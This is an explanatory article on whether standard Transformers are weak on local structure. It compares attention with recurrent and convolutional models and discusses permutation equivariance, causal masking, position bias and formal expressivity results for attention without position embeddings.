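# Why standard Transformers can be weak on local structure: attention, nearby positions and position embeddings

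## How do recurrent, convolutional and attention models treat neighbouring tokens?

The Transformer is a neural network architecture for sequences such as text, speech and music. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it is now the standard architecture for large language models. Its central operation, self-attention, connects each position in a sequence directly to every other position, however far away. Among earlier models, recurrent networks process a sequence one element at a time, and convolutional networks combine each element with a few elements beside it. In both, the nearest elements have the shortest route to the output.

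Some researchers hold that the move to attention left Transformers weak on local structure, meaning the regularities among elements a few positions apart, such as word pairs, phrases, and musical notes that last from one moment to the next. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *R-Transformer* that attention "ignores the local structures that are inherently important in sequences". To compensate, they placed a small recurrent network underneath each attention layer.

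### Predicting the next token

A token is one element of the sequence that a model processes. In text, it may be a character, a word or, in most current language models, a subword. Subwords are fragments from a fixed set that can be combined to spell any unfamiliar word. A language model takes the tokens so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

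*Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of local structure in English. The phrases "the old can opener" and "the old can swim" start with the same three words, but the four adjacent words in each phrase are enough to determine its meaning. In the first, "old" describes a can opener, a kitchen tool, while in the second, "the old" means old people and "can" is a verb.

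Researchers have mostly used one of two methods to represent music as tokens. A frame encoding divides time into equal steps and records which notes sound at each step. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) used 88 binary digits per step, one for each piano key, with a 1 for every key that is down, so a whole chord is a single element of the sequence.

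For Bach's four-part chorales, Huang, Vaswani and colleagues (2018), in *Music Transformer*, unrolled the same kind of grid into single notes: soprano, alto, tenor and bass for one sixteenth-note step, then the same four voices for the next step. In one beat from the opening of the chorale BWV 428, the upper two voices each sing a quarter note while the lower two sing pairs of eighth notes. As pitch numbers (60 is middle C) the beat becomes sixteen tokens:

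67 62 59 45 | 67 62 59 45 | 67 62 57 43 | 67 62 57 43

The bars are only for readability. The sequence has very regular local structure. A long note becomes several identical entries, so a crude rule that copies the token four places back predicts ten of the last twelve tokens correctly.

An event encoding records changes instead. For piano performances, Huang and colleagues used 128 tokens that start a note, 128 that end one, 100 that move time forward by 10 milliseconds to one second, and 32 that set how hard the player strikes the keys. A lone F lasting half a second takes four tokens: set the loudness, start F, move forward half a second, end F. A minute of piano playing at 10-millisecond resolution takes about 2,000 events, compared with 6,000 to 18,000 entries on a fixed grid. But if other notes begin while the F is sounding, their events fall between its start and its end, so the number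 of tokens between two events doesn't measure the time between them.

### Recurrent networks

Each model below turns the token at position t into a list of numbers, the vector xₜ, before doing anything else. A simple recurrent network also carries a second vector, the hidden state hₜ, from one position to the next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write its update as

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

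where W and U are matrices of learned weights, the same at every position, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. A further matrix and a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities, convert hₜ into a prediction for the next token.

Only the current token enters this update directly. Everything older arrives inside hₜ₋₁. Substituting the previous update into the formula makes the order of arrival visible:

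hₜ = g(W xₜ + U g(W xₜ₋₁ + U hₜ₋₂))

The preceding token has gone through one extra round of U and g, and a token k places back has gone through k. The design sets no limit on k, so in principle the hidden state can carry information from the first word. In practice, each round mixes in a newer token, so by default the hidden state tends to retain less about distant tokens than about recent ones. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the two variants that most later comparisons use, add learned gates that help retain old information, but they still process the sequence one position at a time.

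### Convolutional networks

A causal convolution computes each output from the current position and a fixed number of earlier ones. With a width of 3, the formula that Bai and colleagues give becomes

yₜ = f₀ xₜ + f₁ xₜ₋₁ + f₂ xₜ₋₂

The model learns the weights f₀, f₁ and f₂ and uses the same three at every position. Within this layer, each output depends on exactly three tokens, so a token three places back has no influence on it. This makes the preference for neighbours even stricter than in a recurrent network.

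A convolution has a separate weight for each offset in its window, so "one place back" and "two places back" are distinct even before training. Swapping the two preceding tokens changes yₜ whenever those tokens and their weights differ. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that convolution ignores the order of positions inside its window.

Stacking convolutional layers extends their reach. Three ordinary layers of width 3 reach six positions back. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) of Bai and colleagues widens the gaps between the positions each layer uses, typically doubling them from layer to layer. With gaps of 1, 2 and 4, three layers reach 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 positions back without skipping any. A short convolution is a filter only three to five tokens wide that usually works on each coordinate of the vectors separately. Sieberling and colleagues use it alongside attention.

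### Self-attention

Self-attention has no hidden state to pass along and no window. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, write out one attention head, the basic unit of the mechanism, token by token. Three learned matrices turn each vector xᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query stands for what position i is matching against, the key for what a position offers to be matched on, and the value for what it passes on if the match is good. The head then computes

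score: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

weight: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

output: oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query and key point the same way. Dividing it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in each vector, stops the scores from growing simply because d is large. The weight formula is a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. In a model that predicts the next token, both sums run only over positions up to and including i. The causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero weight.

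Suppose an attention head is processing "can" in "the old can", and its scores for "the", "old" and "can" are 0, 2 and 1. The softmax gives weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the output is mostly the value of "old". If "old" were forty tokens further back, its score would still be 2 in the first layer of a model with no separate source of information about order, because the query and key depend only on the two words. By default, every earlier token reaches the output in one step, regardless of its distance.

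A Transformer layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own three matrices, then joins their outputs and mixes them with one more matrix. The original model had eight heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 coordinates each. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a head's output is an average, and averaging over many positions blurs them together. With several heads, one can put its weight on a single position, such as a neighbouring token, while others spread theirs widely.

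Vaswani and colleagues also compared how many steps a signal needs to travel between the two most distant positions in a sequence of length n. The number grows in proportion to n in a recurrent layer and roughly with the logarithm of n in a stack of convolutions with widening gaps, but it is constant in self-attention. They presented this as an advantage of self-attention, since short paths make distant relationships easier to learn. It also means that the path to the previous word is no shorter than the path to a word a thousand places back. Unlike recurrence and convolution, attention does not itself account for token order, so Transformers normally use a position embedding, which is any method of supplying position information to attention, whether added to the tokens or applied inside the attention score.

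### How researchers score the predictions

All these models output probabilities, so the same measures can be used to compare them. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. If the model gave the correct character probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three positions, the NLL with natural logarithms is (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386 nats. With base-2 logarithms it is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits, which is called bits per character when the text is split into characters. Perplexity is e raised to the NLL in nats, here e^1.386 = 4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely characters. Lower is better on all three measures.

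Perplexity also shows roughly how much the nearest words help prediction. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trained three simple counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962. Using the preceding word lowered this to 170, and using the preceding two lowered it to 109. The nearest word therefore saved about 2.5 bits per prediction and the next nearest a further 0.6, so a sequence model that handled the last two words badly would lose a lot of useful information.

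Comparing such figures requires care. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, since choosing among 50 characters is a different task from choosing among 10,000 words. Units also get mixed up. Wang and colleagues reprint, under the label NLL, character-level figures that Bai and colleagues report in bits per character, and anyone who took them for nats would overstate the loss by 44%. In music, the loss may be per frame, covering every note that sounds at one time step, or per note, covering a single voice. Huang and colleagues had to recompute a rival model's loss per note to compare it with their own.

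### What "weak on local structure" can mean

The phrase covers three separate claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

One claim is that attention cannot represent a local pattern, meaning that no setting of the weights would make the model compute it. For a given Transformer and a simple task such as outputting the preceding token, proving this requires a mathematical argument that covers every possible set of weights, whereas one working set written out by hand disproves it. The answer may depend on the number of layers and on whether the model has a position embedding, so a result for one design does not necessarily hold for others.

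A model may be able to represent a pattern and still need far more examples to learn it than a model that starts closer to the solution. Inductive bias is what an architecture and its training favour when the data don't yet determine the answer. A convolution's formula builds in a bias towards neighbouring tokens. Sieberling and colleagues criticise attention for lacking such a bias. They accept that successive attention layers can in principle combine nearby words correctly, but argue that doing so is inefficient. Researchers can test whether an architecture learns more slowly by training different architectures on the same data and varying the amount. A performance gap that shrinks as the data grow suggests slow learning, so a comparison at a single dataset size isn't enough to tell.

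The remaining claim is that trained Transformers make too little use of nearby tokens when predicting. Wang and colleagues seem to have meant something like this when they warned that signals from nearby positions may be very weak, even with position embeddings, because the other positions greatly outnumber the nearby ones. Researchers can test this by changing a trained model's input, for instance by shuffling or deleting the last few tokens, and measuring how much the loss rises. They can also inspect the attention weights directly, though a large weight on a token does not prove that the prediction depended on it.

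Some of these claims can be true of a model when others are false. A Transformer might be able to represent a local pattern but learn it slowly, then rely on it heavily after enough training. This also makes test scores alone hard to interpret. If a Transformer scores a few tenths lower than a convolutional network on a small dataset, any of the three claims could explain the gap, and so could problems unrelated to locality, such as overfitting or a badly chosen learning rate.

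## Why does self-attention start with no preference for nearby tokens?

Convolution and recurrence favour the most recent tokens by design, but the formula for an attention score does not. Before training, an attention head is therefore no more likely to focus on the preceding token than on any other.

### Reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs

In the earlier example, a head processing "can" in "the old can" gave the three words weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the input is "old the can" instead, each word keeps its weight, because moving a word doesn't change its score in the first layer of a model without position embeddings. The output for "can" is also the same vector, because it is a weighted sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Without a causal mask, the vector stays the same even if "can" itself moves, as in "can the old", where its output appears in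 first place.

This property is permutation equivariance: reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and does nothing else. A survey of the field, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), proves it with matrices. Let the rows of X be the token vectors, and let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. PX then contains the same rows as X in a different order. With S for the scores and A for the attention weights, the steps are:

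queries, keys, values: Q, K, V become PQ, PK, PV

scores: (PQ)(PK)ᵀ / √d = P S Pᵀ

weights: softmax(P S Pᵀ) = P A Pᵀ

outputs: (P A Pᵀ)(P V) = P (A V)

The same learned matrices multiply every row of X, so the queries, keys and values move with their tokens, and each score moves with its pair of tokens. The softmax works on one row at a time and treats all the entries in a row alike, so it commutes with the reordering. PᵀP cancels because Pᵀ undoes P, so the result is the old output, AV, in the new order.

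*Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out that all the other operations in a Transformer layer act on each position separately, so the whole layer, and any stack of such layers, has the same property as self-attention. An unmasked Transformer without position embeddings therefore treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of three words.

Convolutions have a different symmetry. If the whole input shifts by five places, so does the output. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls this desirable in a convolution, but calls permutation equivariance undesirable in self-attention because it discards the order of the sequence. A phrase usually keeps much the same meaning when it moves within a sentence, but not when its words change order.

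### What the causal mask changes

The causal mask in models that predict the next token breaks self-attention's permutation equivariance. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes the mask as a filter on a set. In a sequence made up of a start marker, y₁, y₂ and y₃, the first position can attend only to {start}, the second to {start, y₁}, the third to {start, y₁, y₂}, and so on. Moving a token earlier in the sequence adds it to sets that didn't contain it before, which can change the outputs.

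Within each set, though, order still has no effect in a single layer. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, compares the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). At the third position, the layer has the same query and the same set, {a, b, c}, for both sequences, so its output is the same. The mask determines how many tokens a position can read, 16 at position 16 and 1,024 at position 1,024, but doesn't mark which came last. A second layer can distinguish the sequences because it reads the first layer's outputs, which already differ at the first position, where the sets are {a} and {b}. The local patterns a model can recover this way depend on its depth.

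Tsai and colleagues tested how much the mask matters in practice by training a German–English translation model whose encoder reads the German sentence without a mask and whose decoder writes the English one with a mask. The full model scored 34.71 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Removing the position embedding from the masked decoder's self-attention lowered the score only to 34.49, but removing it everywhere lowered it to 14.47. The small drop probably overstates how well the mask can replace the position embedding, since the decoder still got order information from the encoder. In a model with only masked attention, trained on Wikipedia articles, removing the position embedding raised perplexity from 24.28 to 30.92.

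### One token among a thousand

Even when a model has position information, a nearby token competes with all the others for attention weight. Wang and colleagues base their warning about weak local signals on this competition. They didn't quantify it, but that is easy to do with the softmax formula.

If a position can read n tokens and their scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 1/n. Training starts roughly this way. Chowdhury (2026) notes in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that with random starting weights the expected score of every pair of tokens is zero, so position i gives each visible token a weight of about 1/i. Individual scores vary around zero, but the variation is unrelated to distance. The preceding token starts with a weight of about 0.06 at position 16 and about 0.001 at position 1,024. If the 1,024 value vectors are unrelated and each has length 1, their average has a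 length of about 0.03, roughly thirty times the preceding token's contribution.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) makes distance available to the model by rotating queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, but at the start of training it doesn't make near tokens count for more than far ones. A random vector with no favoured direction still has none after a rotation. When Chowdhury measured how strongly each input token influenced the final position of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the profiles with and without RoPE had a rank correlation of 0.99.

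Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, reach the same conclusion from a different direction. They show that softmax weights are the solution to an optimisation problem: put as much weight as possible on high-scoring tokens, while paying a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution over positions. In standard attention that prior is uniform. With a general prior π, the weights become

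αⱼ ∝ πⱼ exp(sⱼ)

which amounts to adding log πⱼ to each score. A preference for neighbours would enter here. For example, a prior that gave half its mass to the preceding token and split the rest evenly among 1,023 others would raise the preceding token's score by ln 1,023, or 6.9, relative to the others. Standard attention has to produce any such advantage through its queries and keys.

### How large an advantage does a neighbour need?

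Suppose the preceding token scores Δ higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

α = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + n − 1)

Setting α to 0.9 gives exp(Δ) = 9(n − 1), so the required margin is Δ = ln(9(n − 1)).

| Visible tokens (n) | Weight when scores are equal | Margin for a weight of 0.5 | Margin for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
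| 1,024 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 131,072 | 0.000008 | 11.8 | 14.0 |

The starting weight is proportional to 1/n, but the margin grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 16 tokens to 1,024 makes the starting weight 64 times smaller but adds only 4.2 to the margin, and each further doubling adds about 0.7. Margins of this size are not extreme for a trained head. If the query and the preceding token's key each have 64 coordinates of size 1 and point the same way, their dot product is 64 and their score is 64/√64 = 8. Making both vectors 7% longer raises the score to 9.1. If the other keys are at right angles to the query, they score zero, and the preceding token gets a weight of 0.9 among 1,024 tokens.

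So dilution doesn't prevent a head from focusing sharply on the preceding token. But the head must still raise that token's score relative to the others, and the token's weight grows slowly at first. A weight α rises with its own score at a rate of α(1 − α), which is about 0.001 at a weight of 0.001 and 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, about 250 times as much. A small improvement in the right score therefore has almost no effect on the output at first, and the gradient for that score is correspondingly small. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, partly offset this, so the slope alone doesn't predict how many training steps a head will need.

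Learning to attend to the preceding token is also easier than the figure for position 1,024 suggests, because training uses every position in a text as an example. At position 2, the preceding token starts with a weight of about one half. Its average starting weight over positions 2 to 1,024 is about 0.006, six times the value at position 1,024. The same query and key matrices serve all positions, so what a head learns at early positions also applies at later ones, but the weight shrinks as the number of tokens grows. If the preceding token's score exceeds every other token's by 4.9, its weight is 0.9 among 16 tokens but only 0.12 among 1,024.

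Chowdhury trained a new Qwen2 model for 100 steps, on one 2,048-token passage at a time, and sharp peaks appeared in its influence profile within about 50 steps. This shows that a network can leave the near-uniform starting point quickly. The peaks weren't specifically at the preceding token, so they are weak evidence of how fast a model learns local structure.

All of this assumes that the head can identify the preceding token. In the first layer of a model without position embeddings, a head can learn to raise the score of the word "old", but not the score of whichever word is one place back.

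### Direct weights in convolutional and recurrent networks

In the width-3 convolution described earlier, the parameter f₁ is the weight of the preceding token, and tokens outside the window don't reduce it. If the three parameters start at similar sizes, the preceding token supplies about a third of the output, whether the sequence has 16 tokens or 100,000. Training then adjusts f₁ directly, using evidence from every position in every text.

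A recurrent network likewise applies the same matrices to the preceding token at every position, and its update does not divide that token's contribution by the number of tokens so far. Attention also shares its learned matrices across positions, but they affect the preceding token's weight only indirectly, through a query, a key and a softmax over all visible tokens.

In return, attention can adapt its weights to the words. A head can give "old" a weight of 0.67 in one phrase and almost none in another, whereas the parameter f₁ is the same whatever the words are.

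Convolutions have a further advantage in detail. An attention head computes one weight for each earlier token and applies it to that token's whole value vector. With eight heads of 64 coordinates each, as in the original Transformer, a token gets eight weights for 512 coordinates. By contrast, Sieberling and colleagues write a short convolution as

yₜ = Σₖ wₖ ⊙ xₜ₋ₖ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, so each wₖ is a list of weights, one for each coordinate, or channel. With 512 channels, the preceding token has 512 weights, each of which may be positive or negative.

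For example, in a frame encoding of music with 88 channels, one per piano key, a weight of 1 on the current frame and −1 on the preceding one gives yₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁. The result is 1 for each note that has just started, −1 for each that has just stopped and 0 for each that is unchanged. Different weights could do this for the bass notes alone and copy the treble. A single attention head can't compute the difference, because its attention weights are all positive and it applies the same value matrix at every position. It can fetch the preceding frame and reverse its sign, but another head or a direct copy of the current frame has to supply xₜ.

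### What happens in a deep stack

Stacking causal attention layers introduces a bias against nearby tokens. Suppose every position in "the old can" spreads its weight evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the output for "can" is one third of each word. The second layer then averages the first layer's outputs, but the vector at "old" is now half "the", and the vector at "the" is still entirely "the" because nothing comes before it.

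| Layers | Share of "the" | Share of "old" | Share of "can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this also happens with learned scores. In a model made only of causal attention layers, with learned matrices of bounded size, the first token's share of the influence approaches 1 at every position as depth increases. A softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so each layer shifts some influence towards the first token. None shifts back, because the first position attends only to itself. The result holds even when each token can attend only to a short window of recent tokens, but convergence is slower.

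A mild preference for neighbours is also not enough to counter the drift. Wu and colleagues analysed a rule that subtracts m from an attention score for each token of distance. Within one layer, this makes attention weight fall exponentially with distance. Across layers, however, the greatest combined influence comes from t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, where t grows with depth. For m = 1, this is about 7 tokens back at t = 12 and 14 at t = 24.

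In one set of experiments, small attention-only networks read eight pairs of items and labels and had to give the label for a repeated item. The training data favoured no position, but deeper networks still leaned more towards early items. In another test, the answer was always in either the first or the last pair. A two-layer network with a causal mask but no position embedding learned to favour the first pair but not the last, while networks with position embeddings learned both. The mask seems to help a network locate the start of a sequence, but not the most recent tokens, which are the nearby ones.

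Actual Transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so part of each token's vector passes through unchanged. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include them by replacing each layer's attention matrix A with

R = (1 − λ) I + λ A

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is, and λ is the share of the result that comes from attention. In the three-word example, setting λ to 0.2 changes the shares after three layers from 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 to 0.19, 0.16 and 0.65.

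Residual connections slow the collapse onto the first token but may not prevent it. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that whether they do depends on the sum of λ over all layers. If the sum is infinite, as it is for any fixed positive λ, the collapse is still complete in the limit. Later tokens keep some influence only if λ shrinks fast enough from layer to layer for the sum to stay finite. For models with a few dozen layers, the limit matters less than how much the tokens have mixed by the last layer.

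To test this, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ for each layer of trained language models and compared the predicted influence of each position with the influence measured from gradients. They expressed the error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the prediction into the measurement, as a fraction of the sequence length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error averaged 0.62 for the theory without residual connections and 0.09 for their own, which includes them. The pull towards early tokens in Wu and colleagues' theorem is therefore real, but much weaker in working models than the theorem predicts.

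Residual connections favour the current token, however, rather than nearby tokens in general. In the three-word example, "can" gains most of the weight, while "old", its nearest neighbour, ends up with the smallest share. Chowdhury derives a formula for longer sequences with evenly spread attention, and it gives the same pattern. Influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-to-last, which is the current token's immediate neighbour, then jumps at the last. In a pretrained Qwen2 model, by contrast, Chowdhury found that the peak at the last token had spread back over the final 10–15% of the sequence. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) also reports a strong preference for recent tokens in four trained models, so training can evidently create a preference that the untrained architecture lacks.

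## Which local patterns can attention without position information not represent?

A previous-token head is an attention head that puts nearly all its attention on the token just before the current one. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved that a single head cannot do this in a Transformer with no position embedding (NoPE). Their definition requires that, for any ε > 0, some setting of the head's weights gives the preceding token more than 1 − ε of the attention at every position up to a fixed length N. They found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google language model that uses RoPE.

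### Why one head cannot find the preceding token

The proof needs only three tokens: a start marker followed by the same word twice. Without position information, both copies of the word have the same key, so at the third position they get the same score, s. If the start marker's score is s₁, the weight on the preceding token is

α = exp(s) / (exp(s₁) + 2 exp(s)) = 1 / (exp(s₁ − s) + 2)

This is always below one half. Raising s doesn't help, because the score of the other copy rises with it. The problem also arises when the copies aren't adjacent. If "the" has occurred 50 times in a passage, no occurrence can get more than 1/50 of the weight, not even one directly before the current word. Repetition is even more common in the chorale encoding described earlier.

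The problem is more serious when different words swap places than when a token repeats. In the first layer, identical tokens also have identical values, so if two copies of "the" share the weight equally, the output is the same as if one copy had all of it. But in the earlier example, "old" had a weight of 0.67 in both "the old can" and "old the can". A previous-token head processing "can" would have to give "old" nearly all the weight in the first phrase and almost none in the second, which is impossible if the weight doesn't change.

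Barbero and colleagues limit their result to a head operating in isolation and make no claim about several layers working together.

### Recovering position from the causal mask

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, wrote out weights that let a NoPE model compute its own positions. Their construction relies on the causal mask and on a start marker at the beginning of every sequence:

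1. One head in the first layer gives every token the same key, so position t spreads its attention evenly, with a weight of 1/t on each visible token.
2. The head's value is 1 for the start marker and 0 for everything else, so its output is 1/t. At position 4, for example, it is 0.25.
3. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, converts 1/t into t.
4. In a later layer, the query at position t contains the numbers (1, −t) and the key at position i contains (i, 1). Their dot product is i − t, so the score falls by 1 for each token of distance.

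A score like this gives the current token more weight than the preceding one. If the feed-forward network also outputs i², a head can instead compute the score 2(t − 1)i − i², which is highest at the preceding token, i = t − 1. At position 5, the scores of the five visible tokens are 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15. Multiplying these scores by 5 gives the fourth token an attention weight of 0.99. A second layer can therefore contain a previous-token head even though the first cannot.

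The conversion in step 3 is the weak point. Kazemnejad and colleagues rely on the theorem that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate any continuous function, which Barbero and colleagues regard as a practical limitation. Numerical precision also limits the conversion, because 1/t and 1/(t + 1) differ by about one part in t. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training that keeps eight significant binary digits, some neighbouring positions beyond 256 would have the same value. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also describes the 1/t signal as weaker than the position information from an embedding.

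Trained NoPE models recover position, although not as neatly as in the construction. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 21 billion tokens of English. Perplexity was 13.10 without a position embedding and 13.05 with a learned vector for each position. The best method tested, the distance penalty that Wu and colleagues analysed, reached 12.51.

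Haviv and colleagues tested for position information in the NoPE model by training a small classifier on each layer's vectors to predict where each token stood among 1,024. The classifier did no better than chance at the first layer, but it could estimate position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors. Its estimates were accurate near the start of a sequence and less accurate later on. An error of a few tokens matters little for locating a word in a long document, but it is too large for a head that has to pick out the preceding token.

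Haviv and colleagues also trained models without a causal mask to fill in hidden words. Removing the position embedding from these models raised perplexity from 4.06 to 147.18, so the causal NoPE model's position information evidently came from the mask. When they shuffled all the tokens before a chosen word in the causal NoPE model's input, the loss on that word rose from about 4 to about 11, which showed that the model used this information. Because the shuffle scrambled local and distant order together, it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the nearest words.

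Averaging may provide a position signal even before training. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports Chi and colleagues' finding that in an untrained NoPE model, the variance of the vectors in each layer decreases at later positions. This fits the earlier point that averaging more unrelated vectors produces a shorter vector. Training then seems to turn such signals into something like a measure of distance. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models and found that NoPE most resembled a design that adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens.

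So a single NoPE head can't find the preceding token, but several layers can, up to some length and given enough precision. How much NoPE worsens prediction varies between experiments. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Wikipedia and got a perplexity of 4.86 with NoPE and 4.46 with RoPE, a gap of 0.085 nats per token. The gap between Haviv and colleagues' NoPE model and their model with learned position vectors was 0.004 nats per token.

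### Two operators: "some time earlier" and "one step earlier"

A construction that works up to some length doesn't show what a model can do when the input may be arbitrarily long. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) answers this question for NoPE models with global attention, where each head can attend to all earlier positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) extends the answer to local attention, where each head reads only a fixed window of nearby positions. In 1-local attention, the window contains only the preceding position.

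Both papers treat a Transformer as a recogniser. It reads a string of letters followed by an end marker, and at the marker it must output "yes" if the string has a certain pattern and "no" otherwise. The same weights must give the right answer for strings of every length, and every number in the computation must come from a finite set, as on a real computer. The mask is slightly stricter than usual because each position attends to earlier positions but not to itself.

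To describe what these models can compute, Li and Cotterell use two operators from temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about sequences:

- Pφ is true at a position if φ was true at some earlier position.
- Yφ, short for "yesterday", is true if φ was true exactly one step earlier.

φ can be a simple statement such as "the letter is a", or another statement built from P, Y, "and", "or" and "not". Li and Cotterell proved that global attention recognises exactly the patterns that P can express, and that 1-local attention recognises exactly those that Y can express. A hybrid model with both kinds of head recognises exactly the patterns that the two operators can express together.

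The correspondence with attention heads is fairly direct. A 1-local head can read only one position, so the softmax gives that position a weight of 1 whatever its score, and the head copies the preceding vector. To compute Pφ, a global head gives a high score to every earlier position where φ holds, and its output shows whether any such position exists.

In the global case, if too many earlier positions qualify, each one's weight is diluted until it rounds to zero, and the head misses them all. Li and Cotterell's earlier paper solves this with a second layer that looks only for qualifying positions at which the first layer detected an earlier qualifying position. There are never many of these, because the first layer stops detecting anything once too many positions qualify. Pφ is true if either layer detects a qualifying position.

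### "Ends in a"

With 1-local attention, recognising strings that end in *a* is trivial. The end marker reads the letter before it, which is the formula Ya.

With global attention alone, no fixed number of layers can determine whether an alternating string (ababab and so on) ends in *a* or *b* at every length. After one layer, the end marker can encode which letters have occurred, but this is {a, b} for both "ab" and "aba". A second layer can also use what the first recorded at each letter, such as "a *b* with only *a* before it". But from the third letter on, every letter has both *a* and *b* before it. The fifth letter's record therefore repeats the third's, and the end marker gets the same information from "abab" and "ababa". A third layer postpones the problem until the seventh letter, and each further layer extends the range by two letters.

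Counting doesn't overcome this limit in long strings. Each new letter slightly changes the proportion of *a*'s, but the change shrinks as the string grows, and a model that can represent only a finite set of numbers eventually rounds it to zero.

Li and Cotterell's 2025 proof uses finite automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read, to cover every pattern. Global attention can match only automata that never return to a state they have left. The smallest automaton for "ends in *a*" has two states, one for "the last letter was *a*" and one for "it wasn't", and an alternating string keeps sending it back and forth between them. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), which builds on the same logic, also notes that P cannot express this pattern.

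### "Contains ab side by side"

The formula P(b and Pa) means that a *b* occurred with an *a* somewhere before it. Global attention can represent this with two layers. P(b and Ya) means that a *b* occurred with an *a* immediately before it, which requires both the P and Y operators.

If *a* and *b* are the only letters, the two formulas are equivalent, because a string with an *a* and a later *b* must somewhere have an *a* immediately followed by a *b*. With a third letter they are no longer equivalent, because "acb" satisfies the first formula but not the second. Similarly, a text may mention a can and, some words later, an opener without containing the phrase "can opener".

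The automaton again shows why P is not enough. After reading an *a*, it enters a state in which a *b* would complete the pattern. If a *c* comes instead, it leaves that state and must return to it at the next *a*.

Local and global attention can each recognise patterns that the other can't. A formula with five nested Y's can look back only five steps, so 1-local attention with any fixed number of layers can't recognise "starts with *a*" in a long enough string. P can express this pattern as P(a and not P anything), which means that at some point there was an *a* with nothing before it.

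Together, they cover all locally testable languages, which are sets of strings where membership depends only on the first few letters, the last few letters, and which short chunks of adjacent letters occur. These languages resemble the n-gram models mentioned earlier, but depend only on whether a chunk occurs, not how often. The formula for the chunk "abc", for instance, is P(c and Y(b and Ya)). A hybrid model can recognise correctly matched brackets without nesting, such as "()()", but not when one pair may contain others, as in "(()())".

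### Why a wider window can be weaker

A window of one position is the most powerful choice. In a window of two, a head without position information can detect that one of the last two letters is an *a*, but not which one. Li and Cotterell proved that for this reason no window larger than one can recognise "ends in *a*" at every length, even with global heads alongside. A convolution can distinguish the two positions because it has a separate weight for each offset.

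A 1-local model can reproduce the effect of a wider window by passing information along one position per layer, but reproducing a window of k may take up to k layers instead of one. With a limited number of layers, 1-local attention isn't necessarily stronger. Position information can also remove the difference between narrow and wider windows. Suppose each token carries its position's remainder after division by 4. A head at a position with remainder 3 can attend to remainder 2, and in a window of four positions only the preceding one matches. In global attention, every fourth position would match, so the remainder alone wouldn't identify the preceding position.

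### Testing the theory on artificial strings

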